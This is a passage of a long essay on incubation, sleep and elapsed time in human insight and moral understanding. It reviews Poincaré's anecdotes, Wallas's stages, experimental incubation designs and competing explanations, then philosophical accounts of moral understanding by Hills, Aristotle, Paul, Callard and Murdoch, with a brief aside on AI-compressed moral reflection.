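# Incubation, sleep and elapsed time in human insight and moral understanding

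## Incubation, insight and the difference between working time and elapsed time

In the psychology of problem solving, incubation is a period in which a person sets an unsolved problem aside. People often report that an answer came to them during such a period, or soon after they went back to work, and many believe that moral questions in particular need one. Suppose two people each spend ten hours thinking about the same moral question, such as whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home against the parent's wishes. One does all ten hours in a single day, and the other thinks for twenty minutes every evening for a month. Both have the same working time, which is the time spent deliberately thinking about the question, but the second person has a much longer elapsed time, which runs from first meeting the question to the final answer and includes every break and every night's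 sleep. Does the second person gain anything, and if so, from what?

The gain might be a better verdict, or the same verdict with more moral understanding, which means grasping why the choice is right well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Psychologists have mostly studied insight, a sudden solution that comes from seeing a problem in a new way, which is narrower and easier to score. Their research on incubation grew out of stories about insight, many of which scientists and artists told about themselves.

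### Poincaré's reports and Wallas's four stages

The best known of these stories comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1854–1912). Around 1880 he spent an hour or two at his table each day for fifteen days, trying to prove that what he later called Fuchsian functions could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee and lay awake while ideas collided and combined. By morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist.

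Soon afterwards Poincaré left Caen, where he lived, on a geological excursion, and he forgot about mathematics while travelling. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He took his seat and carried on with a conversation, feeling perfectly certain, and checked the result when he got home. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, call this probably the most frequently cited anecdote in the field. Poincaré reported two similar solutions. One came on a clifftop walk, after he had gone to the seaside in disgust at his lack of progress on another question. The other came in the street during his military service.

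Henri Poincaré thought that rest might simply have refreshed his mind, but that it was more likely his mind had kept working unconsciously. He believed this unconscious work was productive only when it followed days of conscious effort and was followed by more. It never gave him the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one. He also sometimes felt certain of ideas that turned out to be wrong, especially those that came to him in bed in the morning or evening.

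In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the social psychologist and educationalist Graham Wallas described four stages of creative thinking. In preparation, the thinker investigates the problem from all sides. During incubation, the thinker does not consciously think about it. Illumination is the appearance of the "happy idea", together with the mental events just before it, and in verification the thinker tests whether the idea holds. Wallas also described "intimation", the feeling at the start of illumination that a solution is on its way. Gilhooly (2016) explains in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* that Wallas thought a person who notices this feeling should drop any distracting activity and let the idea finish rising into consciousness. The four stages are still used as a basic model of creativity a century later, although *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person*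 (2026) describes Wallas as widely cited and poorly understood.

Wallas defines incubation as a period of time and leaves open what happens during it. Ritter and Dijksterhuis, summarising his scheme, call incubation a process that occurs while conscious attention is elsewhere. That is a stronger claim, since there may be no such process, so it is safer to use the word only for the period.

Verification also makes the scheme harder to apply to ethics. Poincaré could go home and prove his result, but a person who wakes up suddenly sure about the care home can't prove they are right, and by Poincaré's own account, feeling sure is not enough.

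### Why the recollections are weak evidence

Walter (2017) points out in *Henri Poincaré's life, science, and life in science* that Poincaré gave his account 28 years after the events. Gilhooly finds this curious, because Poincaré was still an active researcher and could presumably have drawn on more recent episodes. The account has some support. According to Walter, the biographer Jeremy Gray has matched its episodes against Poincaré's writings of the time and his letters to the mathematicians Lazarus Fuchs and Felix Klein. Such documents can help to date an idea, but they can hardly establish that it arrived on the step of an omnibus with no conscious thought leading up to it.

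Gilhooly lists three other famous stories as proven false: that Samuel Taylor Coleridge composed the poem *Kubla Khan* in a dream, that complete compositions came to Mozart without error, and that the chemist August Kekulé discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Coleridge's own accounts disagree. In the published preface to *Kubla Khan*, he wrote that he fell asleep in his chair in the summer of 1797 after taking a medicine for a slight illness. In a note on a manuscript of the poem, he instead described "a sort of Reverie" brought on by opium, and dated it to the autumn.

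The story that Dmitri Mendeleev discovered the periodic table in a dream is also poorly supported. History Today's *Discovery of the Periodic Table* repeats the tale that he fell asleep exhausted after three days of worry and the answer came to him, then casts doubt on it because he had been thinking about the question since at least 1860, nine years earlier. Baylor (2001), in *What Do We Really Know About Mendeleev's Dream of the Periodic Table?*, notes that the evidence is a colleague's second-hand account. Archival research suggests that Mendeleev already had the table before the supposed dream, and that a later dream may have shown him a better way to lay it out.

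Kekulé's story is harder to dismiss than Gilhooly's list implies, and is more fairly called disputed than false. Kekulé said that he was dozing by the fire in Ghent, probably early in 1862, when he saw chains of atoms twisting like snakes until one seized its own tail. He first told this publicly in 1890, at a celebration of his benzene theory, and some scholars have accused him of inventing it. Rocke (2015), in *It Began with a Daydream*, is inclined to believe that he was sincere, partly because by then nobody disputed his priority and he had no rival to outdo. Rocke adds that Kekulé could still have misremembered, and that no document can confirm a private mental event.

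Even if every story were accurate, the stories would be a poor guide to whether breaks help. People remember and retell the walk on which the answer came, and have no reason to record the many walks on which nothing happened. We also can't know what Poincaré would have found if he had stayed at his desk in Caen for the same number of hours. Testing whether breaks help requires comparing people who take them with people who keep working for the same length of time.

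### How experimenters test for an incubation effect

The usual method is the delayed incubation design, in which the break comes after some work on the problem. Participants read the instructions and work for a set time. The experimenter then gives them an unrelated activity, such as solving anagrams, for another set time before they return to the original problem. A control group works on the same problem without a break.

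Some experimenters use insight problems, which have one correct answer that people reach by seeing the task differently. Gilhooly describes one from an experiment by Segal, in which a parallelogram lies across a square and the task is to find the sum of their areas. People can get stuck if they try to work out each area separately. The puzzle becomes easy if they see the same lines as two right-angled triangles, because the triangles slide together into a rectangle. Segal let participants work until they felt stuck, gave them 4 or 12 minutes with a crossword or newspapers, and then allowed up to 6 more minutes on the puzzle.

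Other experimenters use divergent tasks, which have no single answer. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list as many uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick, a coat hanger or a paperclip, leaving out its normal use. Researchers count the answers and rate how novel or creative they are. Gilhooly warns that a rare answer may earn a high score even when the participant has only remembered it, so it matters whether the instructions ask for unusual uses. Neither kind of task much resembles a decision about a parent's care, though the puzzle has a right answer that researchers can measure improvement against.

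The control group must have the same working time as the group with the break. In an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues that Ritter and Dijksterhuis describe, one group worked for 5 minutes, did something else for 5 and worked for another 5, while the controls worked for 10 minutes straight. If the controls had stopped after 5 minutes, the other group would probably have done better because they had twice as long to think. Matching the groups on elapsed time would give the controls more working time, as the last row of the table shows.

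| Group | Schedule | Working time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a break | 5 min work, 5 min other activity, 5 min work | 10 min | 15 min |
| Control matched on working time | 10 min work | 10 min | 10 min |
| Control matched on elapsed time | 15 min work | 15 min | 15 min |

Experimenters sometimes choose the last kind of control. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* (2019) describes a study in which two groups generated ideas for 30 minutes, with 6 minutes of rest taken either in one piece or in two, while a third group generated ideas for 36 minutes without resting. The researchers compared the last 10 minutes of each session, and the rested groups produced more ideas, even though they had done less work overall. Rest may not explain the difference, because the unrested group may have had fewer easy ideas left.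 It had been generating ideas for 26 minutes when those last 10 minutes began, and the others for only 20. Comparing total output after equal working time avoids this ambiguity.

An incubation effect is better performance after a break than after the same working time without one. The average effect in delayed designs is modest, about 0.29 standard deviations across 117 studies in a review that Gilhooly cites.

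In the newer immediate incubation design, participants read the instructions and then do the unrelated activity before starting on the problem. They then work on the problem without interruption for a set time, while controls work for the same time but start at once. The design tests whether breaks help only by relieving fixation, which means being stuck on a wrong approach that blocks better ones. People who have not started have had little chance to get stuck, so if a break still helps them, recovery from fixation is unlikely to be the reason.

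The situation of the two people with the care-home question resembles a delayed design, with equal working time and many breaks. But Segal's longest break lasted only 12 minutes, and Ritter and Dijksterhuis note that incubation periods can run from a few moments to weeks, so a result at one end of that range may not hold at the other. Working time is also hard to keep equal outside a laboratory. A person who works on a moral question over a month will also think about it on the bus and in the shower, so the ten hours may really be fifteen. In the laboratory, experimenters can check for this extra thinking by seeing whether people do worse at the unrelated activity when they have an unsolved problem waiting.

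### What elapsed time may contain

When working time really is equal, any difference must come from whatever fills the extra elapsed time. An incubation effect shows that something during that time helped, but doesn't identify what it was. There are three main candidates.

One explanation for incubation is that the mind keeps working on a problem outside awareness while attention is elsewhere. Poincaré proposed this, and his term for it, unconscious work, is still the usual one. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (2026) defends a version in which this work is an analytic search directed at a goal. If something similar happens with moral questions, the person who thinks for a month has had weeks of unconscious work, and the person who thinks for a day has had almost none. The simpler rival account is that during a waking break, a wrong approach fades from memory and the person starts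 again with a clearer view.

Bodily states are another possible explanation. By the tenth hour, the one-day thinker is tired and has not slept since first hearing the question, while the other has slept about thirty times. Sleep may help solve a problem in a way that waking rest cannot, but an experimenter can test this only by keeping the length of the gap constant. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018) reports an experiment that used this approach. Participants made a short first attempt at puzzles with matchsticks, paper and coins, then a longer second attempt. Two groups had a four-hour gap between the attempts, one with a daytime sleep and one awake, and two further groups had no such gap. A difference between the two groups with the gap would point to sleep, since both spent the same time away from the puzzles.

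Elapsed time also allows for new events and experience. In one common type of puzzle, the solver must find a word that links three others, such as "ship", "outer" and "crawl". Ritter and Dijksterhuis explain that coming across the answer, "space", during a break can help a great deal, while "ocean" or "floor" can lead the solver astray. New evidence also helped Kekulé's benzene theory. By Rocke's account, chemists in 1862 believed that they had found two different forms of benzene, which would have ruled out a ring theory. Work by several chemists in 1863 and 1864 showed that this was an error, and new findings began to fit the ring. Kekulé published in 1865. Whatever happened by the fire in Ghent, over the next three years he gained evidence that he could not have reached in 1862 by thinking alone. Similarly, someone who spends a month on the care-home question may visit the home, talk to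 a nurse, or see the parent through a bad week.

These candidates require different amounts of time. Unconscious work, if it exists, might need minutes or weeks. Sleep needs at least a nap and perhaps many nights. New experience needs no fixed amount of time, since a person can have more of it in one busy day than in an uneventful month. Someone who says that a moral question needs time could mean any of the three. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so we have to keep them apart when we draw conclusions about moral understanding from research on breaks, sleep and delay.

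The distinction matters in practice because of the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps. This could take very long if people did all the thinking themselves. AI systems now reason fast enough to suggest an alternative, compressed reflection, in which AI does much of the moral reasoning and the process takes far less elapsed time. Participants would then be like the one-day thinker, with many arguments to consider and few nights or new experiences in between. The hurry would do them no harm if the month-long thinker gains nothing from the extra weeks. If there is a gain, its source matters, because faster reasoning could replace some of what happens in a month but perhaps not the rest.

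## Two views of what a break does: hidden thinking, or a fresh start with new material

Psychologists who agree that breaks help still disagree about why. Some follow Poincaré and think the mind keeps working on the problem outside awareness. Others think nothing gets solved during the break, and that people do better afterwards because they have dropped a bad idea or picked up a useful one.

*A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, by Dodds, Ward and Smith, describes a puzzle that the psychologist Silveira used in 1971. A man has four pieces of chain with three links each and wants to join them into one closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing a link costs 3 cents. How can he get his loop for 15 cents? The obvious method, opening the end link of each piece and closing it around the next piece, costs 20 cents because it takes four joins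 at 5 cents each. Silveira started timing her participants only once they understood this and realized that a straight line of chain would not count as closed.

The answer is to take one piece apart completely. Opening its three links costs 6 cents. The loose links then join the other three pieces into a loop, and closing them costs 9 cents. To find this, the solver has to see one of the four pieces as a supply of connectors instead of another piece to join. Psychologists call this restructuring, a change in how a person represents the parts of a problem and connects them in memory.

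### Unconscious work

Poincaré compared ideas to Epicurus's hooked atoms. When the mind is completely at rest, the atoms hang motionless on a wall. Conscious work unhooks some of them, and they keep flying about after the person stops thinking about the problem. They hit each other, or atoms still on the wall, and now and then two lock together in a new combination. Poincaré therefore didn't think days of fruitless effort were wasted. The effort had set relevant ideas in motion, so any new combination would contain at least one of them.

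Most of these combinations would be useless, so something has to pick out the good ones. Poincaré considered whether an unconscious self might sense in advance which combinations were worth forming. That would make it cleverer than the conscious self, which he said he would hate to accept. He preferred to think that combinations form blindly and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. In support, he noted that when one of his sudden ideas proved false, it would almost always have been elegant if true. Gilhooly objects that this explains selection only in mathematics, and that poetry and physics would each need their own sensibility.

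Wallas believed that during incubation people stop consciously thinking about a problem (the "negative fact") while a series of involuntary mental events takes place (the "positive fact"). He pictured these events as trains of association, in which one idea leads to another. Many trains fail, and a run of failures may last from a few seconds to several hours. The flash of illumination is the end of a successful train. Intimation, the feeling that a solution is coming, occurs when that train is gaining strength and is nearly conscious.

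This kind of process is now called spreading activation. On this model, memory is a network of linked ideas, each more or less active. Activity in one idea spreads to its neighbours and then to theirs, and an idea becomes conscious only when its activity passes a high threshold. Reading the chain puzzle makes "link" and "join" active. While the solver does something else, activity might spread from "link" to "ring", then to the loose rings in a jeweller's drawer, and then to the idea of spare links.

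Gilhooly uses this model to explain how the right idea gets selected without any sense of beauty. When someone sets a problem aside, the goal (here, a loop for 15 cents) stays active, though too weakly to be conscious, and keeps sending activity to ideas connected with it. If the idea of spare links also becomes active, it and the goal strengthen each other until both pass the threshold of consciousness, and the solver suddenly thinks of taking a piece apart. The solver feels the last part of this rise in activity as intimation. The solver still has to do the sum consciously to check that the answer comes to 15 cents.

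This is a modest kind of unconscious work. Gilhooly rejects a more ambitious kind, which would be exactly like conscious work except for the lack of awareness. He borrows an illustration from Kounios and Beeman, in which a man spends all day searching systematically for the solution to an enormous anagram and then goes home. A night-shift worker continues from where he stopped and phones him with the answer. Gilhooly doubts that anything in the mind could do the night worker's job. Systematic work, such as multiplying 364 by 279, requires holding intermediate results in working memory, and on the standard view anything active enough to be held there is conscious.

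The psychologist Ran Hassin disagrees, arguing that unconscious processes can perform the same basic high-level functions as conscious ones. He cites experiments in which people seemed to add and subtract numbers they were not aware of seeing. Gilhooly replies that such numbers might make related numbers easier to think of, but that no one could complete a long calculation this way, because every step must be right.

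Ritter and Dijksterhuis also credit unconscious thought with more than Gilhooly does. In the theory Dijksterhuis developed with Nordgren, unconscious thought organizes scattered information and weighs how much each piece matters until it reaches a settled conclusion that can become conscious. If so, it would suit the care-home question, where the difficulty lies more in weighing a parent's safety against their wishes than in finding a trick. But Ritter and Dijksterhuis acknowledge that experiments on this weighing have had mixed results.

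Gilhooly argues for unconscious work mainly by arguing against two other explanations. He believes his experiments show a benefit from immediate incubation, which counts against recovery from fixation. He also believes they show normal performance on the filler task, the unrelated activity that occupies the break, which counts against the idea that people were consciously thinking about the problem during the break.

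This kind of argument depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives. Gilhooly also says that his account fits small problems on which people have plenty of relevant knowledge, such as listing uses for a brick, but needs more development for laboratory insight puzzles and larger real-life problems. Applying it to the chains, as above, is therefore already a stretch, and applying it to a month of moral reflection is a much bigger one.

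### Four ways a break could help without hidden thinking

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, accepts that people find answers after breaks but denies that they have been working on them unconsciously. In a passage from *The Mind Is Flat* quoted in Learning Subwiki's *Incubation-based studying*, he argues that Poincaré and the composer Paul Hindemith "cannot possibly be right", because a mind busy with other things all day is not free to solve a deep problem at the same time. If Chater is right, something else must explain why breaks help, and psychologists have proposed at least four explanations.

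The best-known version of the fresh-start view is the forgetting-fixation theory, which Smith and Beda (2019) defend in *Old Problems in New Contexts*. It holds that a break helps because inappropriate solutions fade from mind. Someone stuck on the chain puzzle has thought of the end links so often that they come up first whenever she looks for another method. During the break this idea weakens, perhaps because memories decay, because other activities interfere with it or because the mind inhibits it. When she returns, she is more likely to think of taking a piece apart because the end links come to mind less readily, even though she made no progress toward that idea during the break.

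Smith and Beda note that fixation can come from well-learned methods, which work for most problems and get in the way only on the rare ones that need something else. They also propose that wrong ideas become tied to the place where a person had them, so going back to the same desk brings them back. This would explain, without assuming any hidden thinking, why so many stories of insight are set in baths, gardens and buses. Wrong ideas may also be tied to the time when a person had them, in which case changing rooms straight after failing may not be enough to get rid of them.

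On Segal's "fresh look" account, the solver is stuck because she organizes everything else she thinks about the problem around a false assumption. *Incubation in Problem Solving* (2014), a reader's notes on Segal's paper, reports that he called this idea the attention-withdrawal hypothesis. As long as the solver attends to the chains, she bases each new attempt on the assumption that all four pieces must stay whole. Once she turns her attention to a crossword, she stops relying on that assumption, and she can organize the puzzle differently when she looks back. This explanation requires no forgetting, since she may remember the end-link method perfectly well and just no longer organize her other thoughts around it.

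Psychologists have not always distinguished these two explanations. Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Wait to Incubate*, use "fresh look" for both the weakening of mistaken assumptions and Segal's proposal that attention shifts, while Gilhooly's later paper treats Segal's proposal as a variant that involves no forgetting. The difference matters for how long a break needs to be, because forgetting is gradual and a shift of attention takes only a moment.

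Another possibility is intermittent conscious work. Participants are supposed to give the filler task their full attention, but their minds may wander back to the puzzle. Halfway through a crossword, the solver notices that 15 cents pays for exactly three joins. A little later she sees that three joins make a loop out of three pieces, so one of the four has to be taken apart. When she returns to the puzzle, she finishes it in seconds and may say that the answer just came to her. Gilhooly considers this account simple because it explains incubation away without any special process. If it is right, the group given a break worked on the puzzle for longer than the experimenter recorded, and its better score is not a true incubation effect.

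The last explanation is opportunistic assimilation, in which an unsolved problem stays open in memory until something in the surroundings matches it. Seifert and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Christensen and Schunn's *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects* explains that getting stuck leaves "failure indices" in memory, which mark the problem as unfinished. *How Impasse Leads to Insight* (2024) adds that a stuck solver can work out in general terms what a solution would need, such as a missing resource, and store this description with the problem. Someone who has tried the end links and failed might store the need for something extra to join the pieces.

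That evening she sees a neighbour strip a broken bicycle for parts to mend three others. This matches the need she has stored in memory and reminds her of the chains. On this account, the reminder is the moment of insight, and it comes before the solution. She is surprised to be thinking about chains, and while working out why, she sees that one piece could supply the parts for the rest. She does the hard thinking before the break and after the reminder, with only ordinary remembering in between.

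Opportunistic assimilation also relies on spreading activation, so that mechanism alone doesn't distinguish the two views. In Gilhooly's account, activation spreads from the problem and can reach the solution without outside help. Seifert and colleagues propose that it spreads from something the person has just seen or heard back to the problem. Christensen and Schunn call explanations "autonomous" if they need only the passage of time and "interactive" if they need new information. Fading fixation is therefore autonomous, like unconscious work, although it involves no hidden thinking.

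### Where the predictions differ

The five explanations differ on when a break should help. Their supporters state some of the predictions below outright, and the others are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| | Unconscious work | Fading of fixation | Fresh look | Intermittent work | Opportunistic assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate incubation | Helps | No help, nothing to forget | No help, no assumption to drop | Can help | Little help, no failure in memory |
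| Longer break | Helps, perhaps up to a point | Helps until the wrong idea fades | Makes no difference | Gives more chances to think | Helps if it brings more cues |
| Filler task similar to the problem | Hurts | Helps | Makes no difference | Matters only if it leaves attention free | Matters only if it supplies a cue |
| Misleading cues at the start | Not needed for a benefit | Make a break more useful | Make a break more useful if they set a false assumption | No special role | Matter only if they cause an impasse |
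| Useful cues during the break | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The two views conflict most clearly over which filler task should help more. If the mind keeps working on a verbal problem during the break, a spatial task such as mentally rotating shapes should help more than anagrams, which would use some of the verbal resources the problem needs. If the solver instead needs to forget a wrong verbal approach, anagrams should help more because they interfere with it more. However, a benefit from the spatial task may only show that it let tired verbal abilities recover. Gilhooly and colleagues therefore also compared filler tasks in the immediate design, where solvers are not yet tired from working on the problem.

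Immediate incubation is a less decisive test than it seems, because people may form a wrong idea while they read the instructions. The end-link method, for example, occurs to most of us about as soon as we understand the chain puzzle. A few minutes of anagrams could then weaken the wrong idea before people officially start on the problem.

Supporters of unconscious work also disagree about whether it requires people to expect to return to the problem. Ritter and Dijksterhuis think it does, citing an experiment in which distraction improved decisions only when participants knew they would have to make one. Gilhooly cites a study in which people listing uses for a piece of paper benefited from a break even though they didn't expect to return to the task, and he takes this as a sign that unconscious work continues automatically. Both views could be right, for different tasks. But if a benefit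 counts as evidence for unconscious work whether or not people expect to return, then comparing people who do with people who don't can't provide evidence against it.

### Whether something faster could replace the break

If breaks help through unconscious work, extra conscious effort cannot replace the elapsed time. A person could not make up for a lost week by thinking harder on the last day. This does not settle how much time the process needs. Poincaré's breaks lasted days or longer, while Gilhooly and colleagues gave their participants four minutes. Wallas suggested saving time by beginning several problems and leaving each unfinished while turning to the next. Someone with six moral questions could then let them all incubate during the same month, though each question would still need as much time as before.

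On most of the other explanations, something quicker could replace the break. A friend who has never tried the end links isn't fixated on them and can ask whether all four pieces have to stay whole, which might help in ten seconds as much as an hour of forgetting. Someone who has spent days choosing between a care home and leaving a parent alone may be just as stuck, and a sister's question about a live-in carer could help as much as a holiday. If Segal is right, even a short distraction would be enough. If the benefit comes from intermittent work, people could do the same thinking openly at their desks, without a break.

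Opportunistic assimilation allows a shortcut too, because someone can collect useful cues and present them on purpose. But the cues should work best on a person who has already struggled with the problem, since the failed attempts leave it open in memory. A solver who hears about the bicycle before trying the chains has no unsolved problem in memory for it to match. Smith and Beda also predicted that changing the setting would help after a delay but not immediately, because the wrong ideas would at first still be tied to the time of the failed attempt. They used delays of two to three minutes, so the wait need not be long.

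These mechanisms can operate together. Smith and Beda accept that incubation effects may have several causes, and Gilhooly and colleagues suggest that a single break after some work could involve forgetting, unconscious work and occasional conscious thought about the problem. Yuan and Shen (2016), in a commentary on Gilhooly's paper, argue that conscious and unconscious processes operate simultaneously throughout a break. In their view, insight problems need conscious control because the solver has to suppress the wrong approach and replace it with a better one.

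Gilhooly suggests that during a break that follows some work, the wrong approach may have to fade before unconscious work can make progress. If so, the friend's question about the four pieces would save the solver the time it takes to forget the end links, but not the time that unconscious work then needs.

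## Two views of moral understanding: formed by living through time, or by weighing reasons

Suppose the person spending a month on the care-home question has a sister who has nursed dementia patients for twenty years. On the first evening, the sister says the move would be right. She is honest and rarely wrong about such things, so the person could simply believe her and, if she is right, have the correct answer that night. Whether the person would still lack anything depends on what moral understanding is. Philosophers disagree about that, and about whether people have to develop it through experience over time or could in principle reason their way to it in an afternoon.

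### What someone with moral understanding can do

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes a woman called Eleanor who has always enjoyed meat and has only recently noticed that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. If p is a moral claim and q is the reason it is true, then someone who understands why p can, at least to some extent:

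- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude that p from the information that q
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the facts differ a little
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the right explanation in a similar case

Let p be the claim that it would be wrong to tell the parent that the care home is a holiday hotel, and let q be the reason that the parent would then be agreeing to something other than what is going to happen. The thinker could memorize both sentences after hearing them from the sister, but would need the abilities Hills describes to work out how far q still applies in other cases, such as playing along when the parent decides unprompted that the place is a hotel, or dealing with a parent who forgets every explanation within a minute.

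*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys several explanations of why taking moral claims on trust seems odd, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that the habit damages a person's character, and that people ought to be gaining and using moral understanding instead. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, but doubts that anyone would understand more by disregarding a reliable source. That seems right, because someone who has the source's verdict can look for the reasons behind it, which is easier than looking for both at once.

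In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa replies to Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A person whose doctors once lied to them for their own good may see what is wrong with the hotel story long before they can put it into words. In *Moral understanding and knowledge* (2014), Riaz also treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, and thinks its supposed special depth is only a matter of degree.

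This dispute affects how one would test for understanding, since Hills would ask people to explain their judgments, while Sliwa might accept that they reliably judge new cases correctly. But both define understanding by what a person can do at a given moment, not by how long it took to develop.

### Practice, experience and a change in what one cares about

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good at geometry, but that nobody expects a young person to have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. Practical wisdom is concerned with particulars as well as general truths. People learn particulars from experience, and a young person has little of it because "it is length of time that gives experience". In Aristotle's example, someone choosing drinking water can go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that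 the water in front of them is heavy. A student can learn in a lecture that heavy water is bad. Similarly, anyone can learn that a person's settled wishes deserve respect, but it may take years of hearing people say no to tell a settled wish from a passing fear.

Practice takes time as well. Aristotle says that intellectual virtue grows mainly through teaching, and so needs experience and time, while moral virtue comes from habit. People become just by repeatedly doing just things. He thinks wisdom depends on good habits, because bad ones distort what seems worth pursuing, and a clever person who has them would reason efficiently towards the wrong ends.

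Age is only a rough guide to moral understanding. Aristotle says that the young make poor students of ethics, but adds that it makes no difference whether they are young in age or in character. The defect lies in living by passion, which some people still do at sixty. He also advises paying attention to what experienced and older people say even when they can't demonstrate it, because experience has given them an eye to see correctly. This is awkward for Hills, whose list gives so much weight to explanation. The twenty-year nurse may be right about nearly every family she meets but poor at explaining why.

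L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without it, such as the taste of durian, and personally transformative if it changes what they fundamentally care about. Having a first child is usually both. Paul argues that this undermines the ordinary way of making a big decision, which is to imagine what each option would be like and choose the one we would value most. A childless person can't imagine parenthood accurately. Even if they could, becoming a parent might change their preferences, and it isn't obvious whether the old or the new ones should count. Paul suggests that people decide instead by whether they want to find out what the new life is like.

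On this account, the person needs the experience itself, and its length doesn't matter. Neither thinking harder beforehand nor waiting helps. One bite of durian is enough to learn how it tastes. Someone who wonders whether they could care for their parent at home might learn more from one bad night of doing it than from a month of reading about it.

Paul is also writing about choices in one's own life, so her argument applies to moral questions only where the right answer depends on what an experience is like. The care home question is one of these, because whether the move would be cruel depends partly on how it feels to have dementia and be moved. But the thinker can't get that experience by waiting, so they have to rely on imagination and on what they can learn from other people.

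Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks that Paul makes such changes look too sudden, because people don't usually become parents or music lovers all at once. Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. That value doesn't yet fully motivate her, so she may promise herself a small reward for listening to the end. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic". They appeal partly to the person she is now and partly to the person she is trying to become, and in acting on them she acknowledges that her grasp of the music is inadequate.

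On this view, it takes time for what someone cares about to change. Callard's student can't skip to the end, because what she half-hears at each stage lets her reach the next. Someone who finds dementia frightening and visits only out of duty might go through something similar. After many visits, they may come to enjoy the company of a parent who no longer knows their name, and only then see what both of them would lose if the home were two hours' drive away. The steps have to come in a certain order, and for most people the process would be slow. Callard doesn't say how long it takes, and there is no reason to think it takes everyone the same amount of time.

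### The mother-in-law who looks again

Iris Murdoch's best-known example comes closest to isolating the effect of time, because it removes much of what usually happens as time passes. In *The Idea of Perfection*, which The Yale Review published in 1964, a mother (M) feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law (D) good-hearted but pert, brusque and tiresomely juvenile, and dislikes her accent and clothes. M is a very correct person and behaves beautifully to D from the start. The couple then emigrate, or D dies, so nothing D does can explain M's later change of view. M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

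Murdoch aimed this at philosophers such as Stuart Hampshire, who held that thought is mere daydreaming unless directed towards a conclusion in action or judgement. M's outward behaviour never changes, so on a strict version of that view it is hard to say that she has done anything. Murdoch insists that M has been morally active the whole time, trying to see D justly. Murdoch calls this attention, a word she borrows from Simone Weil.

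Suppose M spends an hour looking again every Sunday for three years, about 150 hours in all, and she learns no new facts about D in that time. Would she have ended up with the same view if she had fitted those hours into three weeks, at seven hours a day?

She might not, because each look depends on earlier ones. Once M has tried out the word "spontaneous", she can recall D laughing during the wedding speeches and no longer find it rude, which changes how she sees other memories too. Murdoch describes such words as both instruments and symptoms of learning. So M learns more from 150 successive looks than from repeating the same look 150 times. This gives her a reason to take the looks in sequence, but she could do that in three weeks.

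M's jealousy better explains the delay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch believed that egoism and fantasy stop us from seeing other people clearly, and that we have to quieten the self before we can take in their reality. A jealous woman can keep finding fresh evidence that D is common, however often she looks. Jealousy may take months to wear off, and brooding on D for seven hours a day could easily make it worse. But time doesn't reliably cure it. Murdoch says that M might equally have settled into a hardened sense of grievance, and that we more commonly observe changes for the worse. And if M's jealousy vanished overnight, it is hard to see why she would still have to wait three years.

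The case is less tightly controlled than it looks. Murdoch rules out new facts about D, but in three years M may fall ill, lose a friend, or get to know other young women and find that she likes their bluntness. Experiences like these can change what M means by "dignity", and therefore how she interprets the old evidence about D. Murdoch says that our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty, although the word stays the same. Mac Cumhaill, in *Getting the measure of Murdoch's Good*, adds that what looked courageous at twenty may later seem foolhardy.

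M has probably also done more than 150 hours of looking. Murdoch thinks that attention goes on all the time, even at apparently empty moments, and that we have already done most of the choosing by the time we face an important choice. If so, the conscious work M does now and then between Sundays also counts towards her working time.

Murdoch thinks moral change is slow because we can't suddenly alter what we are able to see, and so can't suddenly alter what we want. That sounds true of most people, but it is an observation about human psychology and doesn't show that the process could never go faster. She also calls M's task endless, since nobody sees another person with perfect justice. But that doesn't determine how quickly someone can make progress, and one person could get further in a month than most people do in a lifetime.

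Other people may be able to speed up M's change of view about D. Murdoch says that M could not do this in conversation with someone else, but later says that M could be helped by someone who knew D and whose concepts M could follow. The two remarks are consistent if the helper supplies the words and M still has to look at D for herself. If a friend told M that D was nervous of her rather than rude, M might reach her new view a year sooner.

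Whether M ends up with moral understanding is a further question. Some people would say she is deluding herself, and Murdoch admits that in real life it might be hard to tell. M cannot check, because D is dead. M might also do badly on Hills's list, because Murdoch thinks that some perfectly good reasons are reasons for very few people: "I can't explain. You'd have to know her." That need not count against M. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) challenges the usual assumption that moral understanding is always understanding why something is so, and M seems to have gained an understanding of a person. If she has, we might expect her to be fairer to the next newcomer to the family.

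### Weighing reasons, at any speed

On the rival view, people come to understand a moral question by finding the relevant reasons and fitting them together. This usually takes a long time because people think slowly and are easily upset, but someone who did it faster would understand the question just as well.

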